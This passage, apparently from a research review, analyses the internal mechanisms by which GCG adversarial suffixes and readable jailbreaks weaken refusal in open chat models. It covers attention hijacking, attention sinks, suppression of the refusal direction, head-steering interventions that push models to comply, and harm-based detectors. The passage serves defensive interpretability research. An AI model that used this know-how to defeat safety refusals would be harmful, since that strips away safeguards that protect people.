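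Successful GCG attacks generally combined a dominant suffix with a suppressed request. Scores for failed attacks varied widely, so dominance does not cleanly distinguish suffixes that work from those that fail. This would be expected if the direction of the suffix's contribution matters, because a suffix could supply most of a layer's output without opposing refusal.

Despite their weaknesses, attention weights were a reasonable substitute for the dominance score in this setting. When Ben-Tov and colleagues replaced the score with a measure based only on the largest attention weights from the suffix to the last template token, the new measure was similarly related to how many requests a suffix worked on. This makes Hu and colleagues' findings more credible as a sign of hijacking, though it doesn't show what the suffix contributes.

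### What the added tokens contribute

Yin, Han and Li (2026) examined this missing direction in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat under several kinds of attack, including GCG, and kept only pairs of prompts in which the model refused the plain request but answered the attacked version. About 10,000 attack prompts yielded 176 such pairs for Llama-3 and 378 for Llama-2.

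Researchers started from the refusal direction in a middle layer and traced it back through the earlier attention heads to find, for each head, the output direction that would strengthen refusal in that later layer. They then looked for heads that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests and whose response changes under attack. In each model, about 20 heads, most of them in the first four layers, contributed less to refusal under attack. A similar number, mostly in the middle layers, contributed more.

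To find out which tokens caused the change, Yin and colleagues multiplied each token's attention weight by how far its vector pointed towards refusal, and compared the results with those for harmless prompts. The request's tokens made little difference in either group of heads, with medians within 0.15 standard deviations of the harmless level. The tokens added by the attack made a large difference, with a median contribution of about −1.5 standard deviations in the early heads and about +1.5 in the middle-layer heads.

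If an attack only drew attention away from the request, the early heads should have been near their level for harmless prompts, but they fell well below it. The added text therefore seems to push against refusal in some heads, as well as taking attention away from the request. In other heads the same text pushes towards refusal, so the effect of attention on the suffix depends on the head. A measure that counts only attention weights would not distinguish between these two groups of heads.

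This evidence is limited for understanding suffixes because it averages GCG and readable jailbreaks together without showing how much each type contributed. The tracing also covers only attention heads and omits the MLPs, which could change the signal on its way to the middle layers. Yin and colleagues found the affected heads mainly in the first few layers, while Ben-Tov and colleagues found the greatest hijacking in the later ones. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the two groups used different models and measured different things. A suffix could push slightly against refusal in an early layer without dominating that layer's output, then dominate a late layer without pushing against refusal there.

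### Attention sinks

One proposed explanation for why these particular suffix tokens attract attention involves attention sinks, which are tokens that receive disproportionately high attention from later tokens. The most familiar sink is the special token that marks the beginning of a text, but punctuation and template tokens can become sinks too.

Sinks seem to be useful in normal operation. A head has to distribute all its attention weight even when no earlier token is relevant. It can leave the residual stream almost unchanged by putting most of that weight on a token whose vector adds very little. *Why do LLMs attend to first token* argues that this protects the model from over-mixing, in which repeated exchanges of information between tokens make their vectors too similar.

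The ICML 2026 workshop paper *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* reports that the tokens of adversarial suffixes tend to become attention sinks. Amplifying the influence of these tokens raised attack success by up to 276%, while weakening it lowered success by up to 84%. The result held across several models and methods of producing suffixes.

The first figure must be a relative increase, because no success rate can rise by 276 percentage points. For example, a rate of 10% would rise to about 38%. An increase this large is possible only if the attack originally worked less than about 27% of the time, so the figure applies to attacks that were fairly weak to begin with. Both figures are maximums, and a typical effect may be much smaller.

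These interventions are causal evidence, but the knockout experiments had already established that an attack depends on the path from the suffix to the template tokens. Weakening the suffix tokens with the most influence on that path would probably make an attack less effective whether or not sinks are special. A stricter test would weaken other suffix tokens by the same amount. If attacks still worked, that would mean they depend mostly on the sinks.

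Sinks and hijacking could be two descriptions of the same thing. A larger attention weight makes a token's contribution larger, other things being equal, so a suffix full of sinks has a good chance of dominating the template tokens. The six-way comparison gives a further hint of this, because GCG suffixes also seemed to reduce the contribution of the template tokens before the request. Tokens of this kind often act as sinks in ordinary prompts, so new sinks in the suffix could be taking over some of the attention they normally receive.

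A token counts as a sink because of the attention weight it receives, whereas a hijacking suffix is defined by what its tokens contribute. Ordinary sinks receive a lot of weight but contribute very little. If suffix sinks did the same, they would draw attention away from the request and shrink its contribution, but they would contribute almost nothing themselves, so the suffix's dominance score could stay low.

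Existing findings suggest that attention sinks in the suffix are active rather than idle. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* traces their effect to changes along the refusal direction that build up over successive layers, which an idle sink would not produce. GCG suffixes also have high dominance scores, so the template tokens take a substantial amount from them. Most plausibly, sink-like behaviour helps the suffix attract attention, and the vectors at those positions then cause the hijacking.

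To confirm this, someone would have to measure attention sinks and dominance on the same suffixes. If a few sink tokens accounted for most of a suffix's dominance score, sinks and hijacking would be largely the same phenomenon. If the dominance came from other tokens, the sinks might be drawing attention away from the request while those other tokens supplied the content.

Earlier studies found that tokens other than the first can become attention sinks, and that these behave much like the first token. They appear at the same layer, persist through the rest of the network and draw a large amount of attention. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues identified a second, fundamentally different class. A suffix token that attracts unusual attention could belong to either class, and the two might respond differently to an intervention.

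The causes of sinks may also vary between models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traced the sink in GPT-2-style models to an interaction between a learned bias in the queries, the first MLP's processing of position information, and structure in the matrix that produces the keys. Models that lack any one of these still develop sinks, so different architectures may produce them through different circuits. A string that exploits the circuit in one model might not become a sink in another, even if both models have sinks in ordinary use.

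### Switching heads off and redirecting them

*Attention Is Where You Attack* (Srivastava and Panda, 2026) found that switching off the heads that attend most to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, rarely removed a refusal in any of three models. Redirecting attention in layers containing such heads removed many refusals in two of them. This suggests that a suffix does more than deprive certain heads of the text they normally attend to, since if that were its only effect, switching those heads off should work about as well.

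Redundancy could explain the difference. Suppose ten heads each add 1 to the refusal signal, and the model refuses when the total is at least 6. Switching off three heads leaves a total of 7, so the model still refuses. If those three heads instead contribute −1 each, the total falls to 4 and the model complies. The remaining heads can make up for a missing contribution, but a redirected head also cancels part of the signal they add.

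The same arithmetic helps reconcile this result with the earlier finding that removing the refusal direction makes models comply. Removing a few heads deletes only those heads' contributions to the direction, whereas removing the direction itself deletes the contributions of every head and MLP, so no other component can make up for the loss.

Yin and colleagues made models comply with most of the plain harmful requests they tested by pushing the outputs of a few early attention heads away from refusal. Without this intervention, the models refused almost all of the requests. Pushing eight selected heads raised compliance to 95.0% in Llama-3 and 81.6% in Llama-2, while pushing about 20 randomly chosen heads produced only 4.0% and 10.2%. The replies they examined stayed coherent and on topic, which suggests that the intervention did not simply break the models.

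The attacks themselves suppressed these heads, among others, so a real attack could work this way. Yin and colleagues claim only that suppressing the heads is sufficient, since attacks may work in other ways too. Their intervention also acts directly on the heads' outputs, whereas a suffix has to produce the same effect through the tokens the heads attend to.

Switching heads off may have had so little effect not only because of redundancy but also because some of the heads that Srivastava and Panda removed had little to do with refusal. A head that attends to the system prompt doesn't necessarily contribute to refusal, and chat models refuse many harmful requests without any system prompt. Arditi and colleagues selected heads by their direct contribution to the refusal direction, and Yin and colleagues by how their contribution changed under attack, so the three groups of heads could overlap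 very little. A cleaner test would compare switching off the heads that a suffix suppresses most with pushing those same heads against refusal, in the same model and on the same requests. If the model still refused with the heads off but stopped refusing when they were pushed, it would be much clearer that the suffix needs to supply something of its own and can't succeed just by hiding the request.

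## How the refusal signal is weakened across layers

A suffix changes what attention brings to the last template token, but the model computes the first word of its reply from that token's whole residual stream, which includes everything the attention and MLP layers have added. Projecting the residual stream onto the refusal direction at each layer roughly shows how the refusal signal grows and where a suffix keeps it low.

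### How the signal normally builds up

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the refusal signal is a running total. With $n$ for the last template token and $\hat{r}$ for the refusal direction, the signal that reaches layer $L$ is

$$\hat{r}^{\top}x_n^{(L)} \;=\; \hat{r}^{\top}x_n^{(1)} \;+\; \sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\Big(\sum_h c^{(l,h)} + m^{(l)}\Big)$$

Here $c^{(l,h)}$ is the direct contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m^{(l)}$ is the output of that layer's MLP, projected onto the same direction. A layer can lower the total only by adding something that points away from refusal. The starting term is the same for every prompt because the last template token is always the same, so any difference in the total between a harmful and a harmless prompt must come from what the layers add.

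Layer-by-layer plots usually show cosine similarity instead of the raw projection, because residual-stream vectors tend to grow longer across layers and the projection would grow with them. However, cosine similarity falls both when the refusal component shrinks and when that component stays the same but the vector grows in other directions.

Researchers also tend to extract one direction from a single layer and apply it to every layer. Yin and colleagues took theirs from layer 12 in Llama-3-8B and layer 14 in Llama-2-7B, and they note that the direction emerges stably in the middle layers but rarely in the early ones. When the reading in an early layer is low, the model may therefore still hold information about harm there, along a different direction.

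The layers that best distinguish harmful from harmless prompts are not necessarily the ones that determine whether the model refuses. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example from Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers. The researchers computed a separate direction for each layer and measured how well it separated the two kinds of prompt, using Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages in units of standard deviation. Separation was strong in every layer above the fourth and strongest in layers 6 to 10, where d ranged from 2.39 to 2.49. Yet at layer 7, where d was 2.49, no strength of intervention could both stop the model from refusing harmful prompts and make it refuse harmless ones. The researchers finally chose a direction from another layer. With that direction removed, the model refused none of the harmful prompts, and with it added, the model refused 93.8%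 of the harmless ones.

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for the steps between recognizing harm and refusing in two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. In each layer they kept the ten features closest to the refusal direction, estimated how strongly each one affected the first word of the reply, and selected the 20 most influential. They repeated this for seven categories of harmful request. They treated the features that appeared in every category, seven in Gemma and ten in Llama, as refusal features, and those that appeared in only some categories as harm features.

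Reversing the harm features lowered the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Reversing a random set a hundred times as large lowered it by only 5% and 19%. The model also became much less likely to begin with "I", the usual first word of a refusal. This supports a sequence in which features for particular harms, often active on a word such as "bomb", feed more general refusal features, whose activity peaks at the template tokens before the reply. The split between the two sets is rough, because Yeo and colleagues sorted features by how many categories they appeared in and counted any feature not shared by every category as a "harm feature".

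### The signal under one suffix

Arditi and colleagues studied a single suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat and plotted how similar the model's activations were to the refusal direction at each layer. They used the harmful instructions from their attention analysis and, for comparison, 128 harmless ones.

The similarity was very high for the harmful instructions alone and stayed high with a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, it dropped so far that the curve closely resembled the one for harmless instructions. Along this one direction, the model's state just before the reply was much like its state for an ordinary question, even though the harmful request was still in the prompt.

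The drop in the refusal signal matches the fall in the direct contributions of the eight main refusal heads. Each head's contribution is added to the running total, so at least part of the drop occurs because these heads contribute less.

### Strong and weak suffixes in four models

Because a single suffix might be unusual, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues repeated the layer-by-layer measurement on Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. For each model, they ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, producing 10,000 suffixes. They ranked the suffixes by the share of requests on which they worked and compared the three best with the three worst.

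Harmful requests without a suffix had the highest average similarity to the refusal direction. The three least successful suffixes lowered it slightly, while the three most successful lowered it greatly. This pattern appeared in all four models, which differ in size, developer and safety training.

The three least effective suffixes also came from a GCG search and consist of the same sort of jumbled tokens as the successful ones, so this comparison controls for both factors, which a comparison with random strings can't do. Suppression of the refusal signal is associated with a suffix's success, so strange-looking text at the end of a prompt isn't enough to explain it.

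The plot shows only six suffixes per model, all from the extremes of the ranking, and it can't show the direction of causation. It also uses cosine similarity, which could fall only because a suffix adds a lot in other directions. That seems unlikely to be the main explanation, because Ball and colleagues also measured the suffix push with the raw projection, and suffixes with a larger push were more successful in every model.

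Vicuna differs from the other three models. It answers some of the harmful requests without any suffix, and the similarity between its activations and the refusal direction varies most from one request to the next. Its refusal signal is often lower than theirs even before a suffix is added.

### A missing signal or a cancelled one

The total refusal signal can be low for two reasons. The components that usually write it may stop doing so, or they may continue while other components write roughly as much in the opposite direction. The total alone doesn't show which has happened.

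| Situation | Usual refusal heads | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | +8 | 0 | 8 |
| Suffix, signal never written | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suffix, signal written and cancelled | +8 | −7 | 1 |

The similarity curve that Arditi and colleagues found is some evidence against the suffix erasing a finished signal in later layers. Erasure would make the similarity first climb, as it does for a plain harmful request, and then fall, but the curve stays near the one for harmless requests. The suffix could still cancel the signal in the same layers that write it, because the positive and negative terms would then offset each other before the total had risen.

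The fall in the heads' own contributions is more direct evidence, and it favours the explanation that the refusal signal is never written. The timing in Gemma2-2B also fits this explanation. In the example that Ben-Tov and colleagues analyzed layer by layer, the request's share of the attention output began to fade after about layer 7, whereas Yeo and colleagues found the most effective refusal direction for the same model in layer 15. The request seems to lose its influence while the signal should still be forming. One example is weak support, but it is consistent with the result in Qwen.

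Other findings suggest that some cancellation happens too. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* reports that the sink tokens in a suffix cause changes along the refusal direction that cumulatively suppress the residual stream's alignment with refusal. Each layer seems to take something from those tokens that opposes refusal, and these effects add up. However, the suppression would also look cumulative if every layer just added a little less to the refusal signal than usual, so the result favours cancellation without proving it.

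Yin and colleagues found that parts of the model still produce the refusal signal during successful attacks. They averaged the size of attention heads' contributions to this signal from the middle layers onwards. In Llama-2, the average was 0.397 for plain harmful requests and 0.222 for successful attacks, so more than half of it remained. In Llama-3, it fell from 0.0086 to 0.0062. Suppressing the heads that respond more strongly under attack lowered the averages further, to 0.181 in Llama-2 and 0.0053 in Llama-3, which suggests that those heads help sustain the signal but aren't its only source.

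These averages ignore sign, so a head that pushes hard against refusal raises them as much as one that pushes equally hard towards it. The activity that remains therefore isn't all refusal signal. The tokens an attack adds push some heads against refusal and others towards it, so some of their contributions will cancel.

Most likely, an optimized suffix makes the main refusal heads write less of the refusal signal by drawing their attention away from the request, and the suffix tokens also partly counteract the signal. For GCG in particular, the first effect has stronger support, because Yin and colleagues' evidence for the second pools GCG with readable jailbreaks. Measuring how much each effect contributes would require the signed contribution of every head and MLP for the same suffix. Arditi and colleagues' method can provide this, but they concentrated on eight heads.

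### What happens to harm and refusal features

Yeo and colleagues wanted to study GCG suffixes with their two sets of features, but found GCG ineffective on both of their models. Gemma-2-2B, one of the two, is not immune to GCG, since Ben-Tov and colleagues collected many successful GCG attacks on it. A different search set-up could explain the failure, as could a stricter standard of success. Yeo and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the HarmBench classifier classified the reply as doing what the request asked.

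They instead used a collection of readable suffixes, phrases that present the request as fiction or satire. The full phrase lowered the activity of the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. Reversing the harm features, which feed the refusal features, lowered it by 50% in Gemma and 49% in Llama, so the phrase had a larger effect than this intervention in Gemma but a smaller one in Llama.

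The researchers also added the suffix one token at a time. In an example from Gemma, adding a single framing word caused a sudden drop in the refusal features' activity, and reversing the harm features after that made little further difference. Yeo and colleagues conclude that certain critical tokens affect the refusal features much as disabling the harm features does. This would fit a refusal signal that is never written, because the harm features would no longer be driving refusal. A simpler possibility is that the word had already removed most of the refusal features' activity, leaving little for a second intervention to remove.

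Yeo and colleagues measured how much both sets of features weakened under another kind of attack, in which harmful requests are reworded to look innocent. They had GPT-4o rewrite these requests to be openly harmful, kept the cases in which the model being studied refused the open version, and compared the two versions.

| Model | Outcome of the reworded request | Drop in refusal features | Drop in harm features |
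|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Model complied | 73% | 49% |
| Gemma | Attack failed | 18% | 30% |
| Llama | Model complied | 40% | 10% |
| Llama | Attack failed | 10% | 5% |

In both models, the refusal features fell about four times as much in successful attacks as in failed ones. The harm features also fell more in successful attacks, but they distinguished success from failure less clearly in Gemma and hardly changed in Llama. The large differences came mainly from the final template tokens.

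Rewording a prompt removes harmful words, so some loss of harm features is expected. A suffix leaves those words in place, and the causal mask prevents it from changing the model's vectors for them, so any loss of harm features would have to occur at the suffix itself or at the template tokens after it.

*From Stories to Features* (2026) examines which interpretable features change most under GCG. The researchers ran a faster variant of GCG on two standard sets of harmful requests and compared the model's state at the last template token with and without the suffix. Across models, the suffixes shifted safety-related features towards their opposites, including features labelled "harmful-content generation", "proxy objectives" and "secret disclosure".

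If the labels are right, a suffix weakens one refusal signal and also moves the model towards a state that differs from ordinary compliance with a harmless request. This may be why a projection can look harmless while the model's full state does not. However, the researchers selected the features that changed most, and this comparison did not establish that any of them caused the model to comply. Several features could also each capture part of the same movement away from refusal, since related features often point in similar directions.

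### When suppression is enough for an attack

Arditi and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction made 13 models comply. Their intervention is stronger than anything a suffix can do because it erases the direction at every position, including those of the request, while a suffix can affect only the positions after the request.

Yin and colleagues made models comply by pushing the outputs of a few heads away from refusal. Their experiment is closer to a real attack because it changed those outputs only at the last template token. Weakening the refusal signal at this one position can therefore be enough to make a model comply, at least when the intervention is direct.

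The HarmBench results of Arditi and colleagues suggest that suffixes can also do something other than weaken the refusal signal. They compared models whose refusal direction they had permanently removed with intact models under GCG attack, which used a separate suffix for each request. They kept each developer's default system prompt.

| Model | Success with the direction removed | Success with GCG |
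|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 34.5% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 28.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 83.5% |

If a suffix worked only by suppressing this direction, removing the direction should work at least as well. It did in the Qwen models, but GCG did better in the Llama-2 models, succeeding about eight times as often at 70 billion parameters. Without the system prompt, removing the direction succeeded in 61% to 80% of cases in Llama-2, so the system prompt seems to add some resistance that doesn't depend on this direction. A suffix optimized with the prompt in place could overcome that resistance too. GCG also fitted a string to each request, which may have helped the model give an answer that the classifier would accept.

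Some refusals also remain in other models after the direction is removed. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), steering against a single direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20% and left the model's behaviour on harmless ones unchanged. Nearly three in ten of the original refusals remained, though the researchers treat the result as a success for the single-direction account. They took the direction from a layer where harmful and harmless prompts were most clearly separated. The results from Llama-3.2-3B show that such a layer can be a poor place to control refusal, so a direction from a different layer might have removed more refusals.

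In the larger Qwen 3 models, Winninger found that removing one direction failed however he extracted it, so the choice of layer or method is less likely to explain the failure. Developers can also build in such redundancy on purpose by training a model to refuse along several directions. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trained models this way, and no attack it tested suppressed all the directions at once.

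The model also doesn't shift smoothly from answering to refusing as the signal strengthens. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) reports that removing the refusal direction often gets the model to answer, while adding it doesn't reliably produce a coherent refusal. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the direction in layer 16 at a strength of 0.5 cut the share of answers from 100% to zero, but explicit refusals reached 84% only at a strength of 2. At strengths in between, the model often neither answers nor properly refuses. A suffix may therefore have to lower the signal well below the level where clear refusals break down before the model answers, and a suffix that lowers it only partway could produce a useless reply.

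Movement in other directions seems to matter less than movement away from refusal. Ball and colleagues measured how far each suffix shifted the model's state at right angles to the refusal direction. Larger shifts were associated with more jailbreak success in all four models. The association was much smaller once they accounted for how far the suffix pushed the state away from refusal and how strongly the request activated refusal, and it was negative in Vicuna and Llama-2. The measure ignores the direction of the shift, so it could miss a small change in an important direction.

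Searching directly for strings that suppress the refusal signal has given mixed results, which suggests that an attack needs more than suppression. Ball and colleagues found that rewarding suppression too heavily produced fewer successful attacks than not rewarding it at all. Two 2026 versions of another study report opposite results about where suppression matters. *Accelerating Adversarial Suffix Optimization via Continuous Relaxation and Activation-Guided Objectives* reports that suppressing refusal at one layer and position works better than suppressing it everywhere, and concludes that safety representations are localized. The later version, *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026), reports the reverse and concludes that they are distributed. Neither conclusion should be relied on heavily until someone explains why the result changed.

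Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, studied what it takes to restore a refusal after a jailbreak has worked. Each change they made set one sparse feature at one token to its value at the matching position in the plain request, which the model refuses. At each step they picked the change that, by a gradient estimate, would bring the probabilities for the first word of the response closest to those for the plain request, and they continued until the model refused. In tests on 50 jailbreaks, Llama-3.1-8B needed about six changes on average. Earlier methods, adapted to the same task, usually failed even after 20.

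In the early layers, the most important changes were at tokens in the user's text, which would include the suffix in a suffix attack. In the later layers, they were almost entirely at punctuation and template tokens. This agrees with Ben-Tov and colleagues, who found that the effect starts in the user's text and then moves to the template.

One direction can be a combination of several sparse features, so the need for several changes doesn't by itself contradict the idea of a single refusal direction. Kumar and Ahuja argue more broadly that different jailbreaks may strengthen or suppress different concepts, and that the same strategy may succeed for one category of harm and fail for another. Their sample covers many kinds of jailbreak, so it doesn't show how much the set of changes would vary among GCG suffixes alone.

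## Whether the model still registers the request as harmful

A weak refusal signal has two possible explanations. The suffix may make the model represent the request as harmless, so that the model answers it like any ordinary question. Or the model may still register the harm, but the suffix stops this from leading to a refusal. The reply could be the same either way, but in the second case the model's activations would still represent the request as harmful, which could help in detecting the attack.

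### What the causal mask settles

Part of the question has an answer that needs no experiment. Suppose the request $q$ ends at position $m$ and the suffix $s$ begins after it. For every layer $l$ and every position $j$ up to $m$,

$$x_j^{(l)}(q, s) \;=\; x_j^{(l)}(q)$$

so the residual stream at the request's own tokens is identical with and without the suffix.

The proof goes layer by layer. Before the first layer, both vectors are the embedding of the same token at the same position. If the two runs agree up to position $m$ in one layer, attention at those positions combines the same vectors with the same weights, because the causal mask excludes everything later. The MLP then transforms the same input, so the runs also agree in the next layer. In practice, the runs may differ only because of rounding errors or because the tokenizer merges the end of the request with the start of the suffix.

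A suffix therefore can't make the request look harmless at the request's own tokens. The model computes the same vectors for a word such as "bomb" whether or not a suffix follows, and later positions can draw on them. The suffix can change only how much information those positions take from the request and how they use it.

This doesn't settle whether the model treats the whole prompt as harmful. "How do I kill a child" is alarming and "How do I kill a child process in Linux" is a routine programming question, yet the model's vectors for the shared words are identical. A model that answers the longer question has taken the rest of the sentence into account, not overridden a warning. The first account of suffixes could likewise still be correct if the later positions combine the request and the suffix and treat the whole as harmless. Testing this requires a measure of harmfulness at those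 positions that doesn't simply measure refusal again.

### Telling harm apart from refusal

The refusal direction can't measure whether the model registers a request as harmful separately from whether it refuses, because the model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts used to compute the direction and answers nearly all the harmless ones. Only harmful prompts that the model answers and harmless prompts that it refuses can separate harm from refusal.

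| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Usual harmful set | Harmful requests that slip through |
| Harmless request | Questions that only sound dangerous | Usual harmless set |

Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used all four groups to study Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B chat models. The harmless questions that Llama-3 refused included one about how to "strangle options", a trading strategy.

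The researchers compared three models' activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the template tokens that follow it. At the end of the instruction, activations grouped by whether the prompt was harmful, so those for a harmful request that a model answered still resembled those for harmful requests it refused. At the last template token, they grouped by whether the model refused. The researchers also tried the two tokens before the end of the instruction and the other template tokens, but only the last token of the instruction separated harm from refusal in all three models. When they removed the template tokens, the models refused far less often.

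To score a prompt, Zhao and colleagues took its activation $h^{(l)}$ at the last instruction token and compared it with the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions, $\mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmful}}$ and $\mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmless}}$, across all $L$ layers:

$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h^{(l)}, \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmful}}\big) - \cos\big(h^{(l)}, \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmless}}\big)\Big]$$

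A positive score means that the prompt is closer to the harmful average than to the harmless one. The paper calls this the model's "belief" of harmfulness, but the word refers only to this comparison. A corresponding refusal score uses the last template token. In Llama-2, harmless questions that the model refused had low harmfulness scores, while many harmful requests that it answered had positive ones.

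The difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions, taken at the last instruction token, gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama-2, its average cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Still, adding either direction made Llama-3 refuse harmless instructions, up to 94% of them with the harmfulness direction and up to 100% with the refusal direction. In Llama-2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction at causing refusals.

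Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which the two directions should have opposite effects. After each instruction, they asked whether the prompt could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. To report harm, the model therefore had to use a word that sounds like agreement.

The model normally answers "No" for a harmless instruction. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a harmful instruction, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

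This is good evidence that the two directions do different things, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's assessment of harm. "No" is also a refusal-like word, so the refusal direction could make the model more likely to say it directly, which would hide a change in the assessment. The researchers also added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to all tokens, including the template, because adding it to the instruction tokens alone had almost no effect. According to a reply in the LessWrong discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the results become mixed if the question doesn't demand one of the two words, and the model sometimes ignores the question and declines to answer.

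### The harmfulness score with a suffix attached

Zhao and colleagues applied their scores to three kinds of successful jailbreaks: GCG-style adversarial suffixes, persuasive rewritings of the request, and prompts that place the request in a scenario such as a role-play. The harmfulness score also works as a detector, classifying a prompt as harmful if the score is positive. Its accuracy on these jailbreaks is therefore the share whose activations were still on the harmful side.

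| Model | Adversarial suffixes | Persuasion | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100% | 41.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3 8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% |

These figures favour the second account for suffixes. The refusal score was generally negative in suffix attacks, but the harmfulness score was nearly always positive. Persuasive attacks often lowered both scores, so the first account may be right for many of them. These attacks reword the request itself instead of adding a string to it, so findings about jailbreaks in general may not apply to suffixes.

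The meaning of the suffix result depends on which token the researchers took the reading from. In a plain prompt, the last token of the instruction is the last token of the request. With a suffix, the user's text ends in the suffix, so the paper's definition implies a reading at the last suffix token, although this isn't explicit in the paper.

The vector at the last suffix token still contains enough information about the request to resemble the vectors of harmful instructions. Finding this resemblance at the end of the request instead would have revealed nothing about the attack, because the vector there is the same whether the attack works, fails or is absent.

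That resemblance is relative, though. The two averages come from ordinary instructions, so the last token of a jumbled string may be far from both. A small difference would then decide the sign of the score, and some general property of GCG strings could be enough to make it positive, or "harmful". Attaching the same suffixes to harmless requests would test this. If the scores stayed positive, the detector would be responding to strange text rather than to harmfulness.

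Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier, gives some outside evidence that a harmful request is still readable when a suffix follows it. In the same comparison, it flagged 97.8% to 100% of the suffix attacks but at most 17.8% of the persuasive ones. The classifier could also be reacting to the strange text, though that explanation is less simple.

### Evidence that jailbreaks make requests look less harmful

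By contrast, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) report in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce a model's perception of harmfulness. They also extracted a vector from one class of jailbreaks and used it to make other classes less effective, including some with very different content. This suggests that many jailbreaks share a mechanism, which the researchers propose may be the reduced perception of harmfulness. Lin and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that successful attacks move a harmful prompt's representation towards those of harmless prompts.

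The evidence that this movement causes jailbreaks to succeed is limited. The 2024 preprint of *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, which included GCG on three of its four models, found no clear link between how far a jailbreak lowered the harmfulness reading and how often it worked. This could be because the model complies once the reading falls below some threshold, after which lowering it further makes no difference. But that would be hard to tell apart from no effect, and the researchers describe their evidence as correlational.

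Token position probably explains much of the disagreement with Zhao and colleagues. The preprint measured harmfulness at the tag that ends the user's instruction, which is a template token. If prompts at that position group by whether the model will refuse, a direction that separates refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones is close to a refusal direction. Successful jailbreaks would then score low on harmfulness simply because the model is about to comply. The same objection applies to earlier findings that jailbreak prompts resemble harmless ones at the last template token.

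A direction also depends on the prompts used to compute it. Joad and colleagues found this for refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more than refusal directions. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. In the question test on prompts from that category, subtracting the category's own harmfulness direction made the model answer "No" in up to 100% of cases, compared with 32% for the political campaigning direction and 52% for a direction averaged over all the categories.

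A single harmfulness direction can leave out much of what the model represents about a particular kind of harm. If a jailbreak lowers the reading along one direction, the model may still represent the harm along another.

The choice of layer may add to the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues average their score across all layers, so high values in the early and middle layers could hide a negative value in a late layer. A researcher who looked only at that layer could reach the opposite conclusion from the same activations.

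For GCG suffixes, both sets of findings can be right. Activations at the end of the suffix can still resemble those of a harmful request, while activations a few tokens later, at the end of the template, resemble those of an ordinary question. The suffix would then interfere with the step from registering harm to refusing, which fits the evidence that its effect passes through the template tokens. The comparison by Zhao and colleagues supports this most directly, because it measured both scores on the same attacks.

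### Harm signals that survive an attack

Yin and colleagues looked in individual attention heads for signals that survive an attack. Some heads' contribution to refusal fell or rose under attack, but a larger group distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones and stayed fairly stable when an attack succeeded. This group included 80 heads in Llama-3-8B, about two thirds of those that responded to harm, and 43 in Llama-2-7B, just over half. The standard for "stable" is loose, since a head's distributions of scores with and without an attack need only overlap by more than half.

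The researchers built a detector from the parts of the model that best distinguish harmful from harmless prompts and compared it with the model's own refusals. They measured both by F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts that are flagged with the share of flags that are correct. A perfect score is 1. On SALAD-Bench, a set that includes attacks, Gemma-2B's refusals scored 0.270 and the detector scored 0.976. On WildJailbreak, a set of readable jailbreaks, Qwen-7B's refusals scored 0.483 and the detector scored 0.907.

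Llama-2 improved much less. Its score rose from 0.581 to 0.649 on SALAD-Bench and fell from 0.885 to 0.880 on WildJailbreak. Neither these figures nor the classification of the heads is specific to GCG.

Yin and colleagues describe the surviving signals as representations of harmful meaning, but their measurements don't quite establish that. They scored each head by its contribution to a refusal direction, so here too the scores may reflect refusal rather than harm. The heads that became more active under attack were also responding mainly to the added tokens, so their activity may indicate only that the prompt looks like an attack. That would be useful for detecting attacks, but it wouldn't show that the model still registers the request as harmful.

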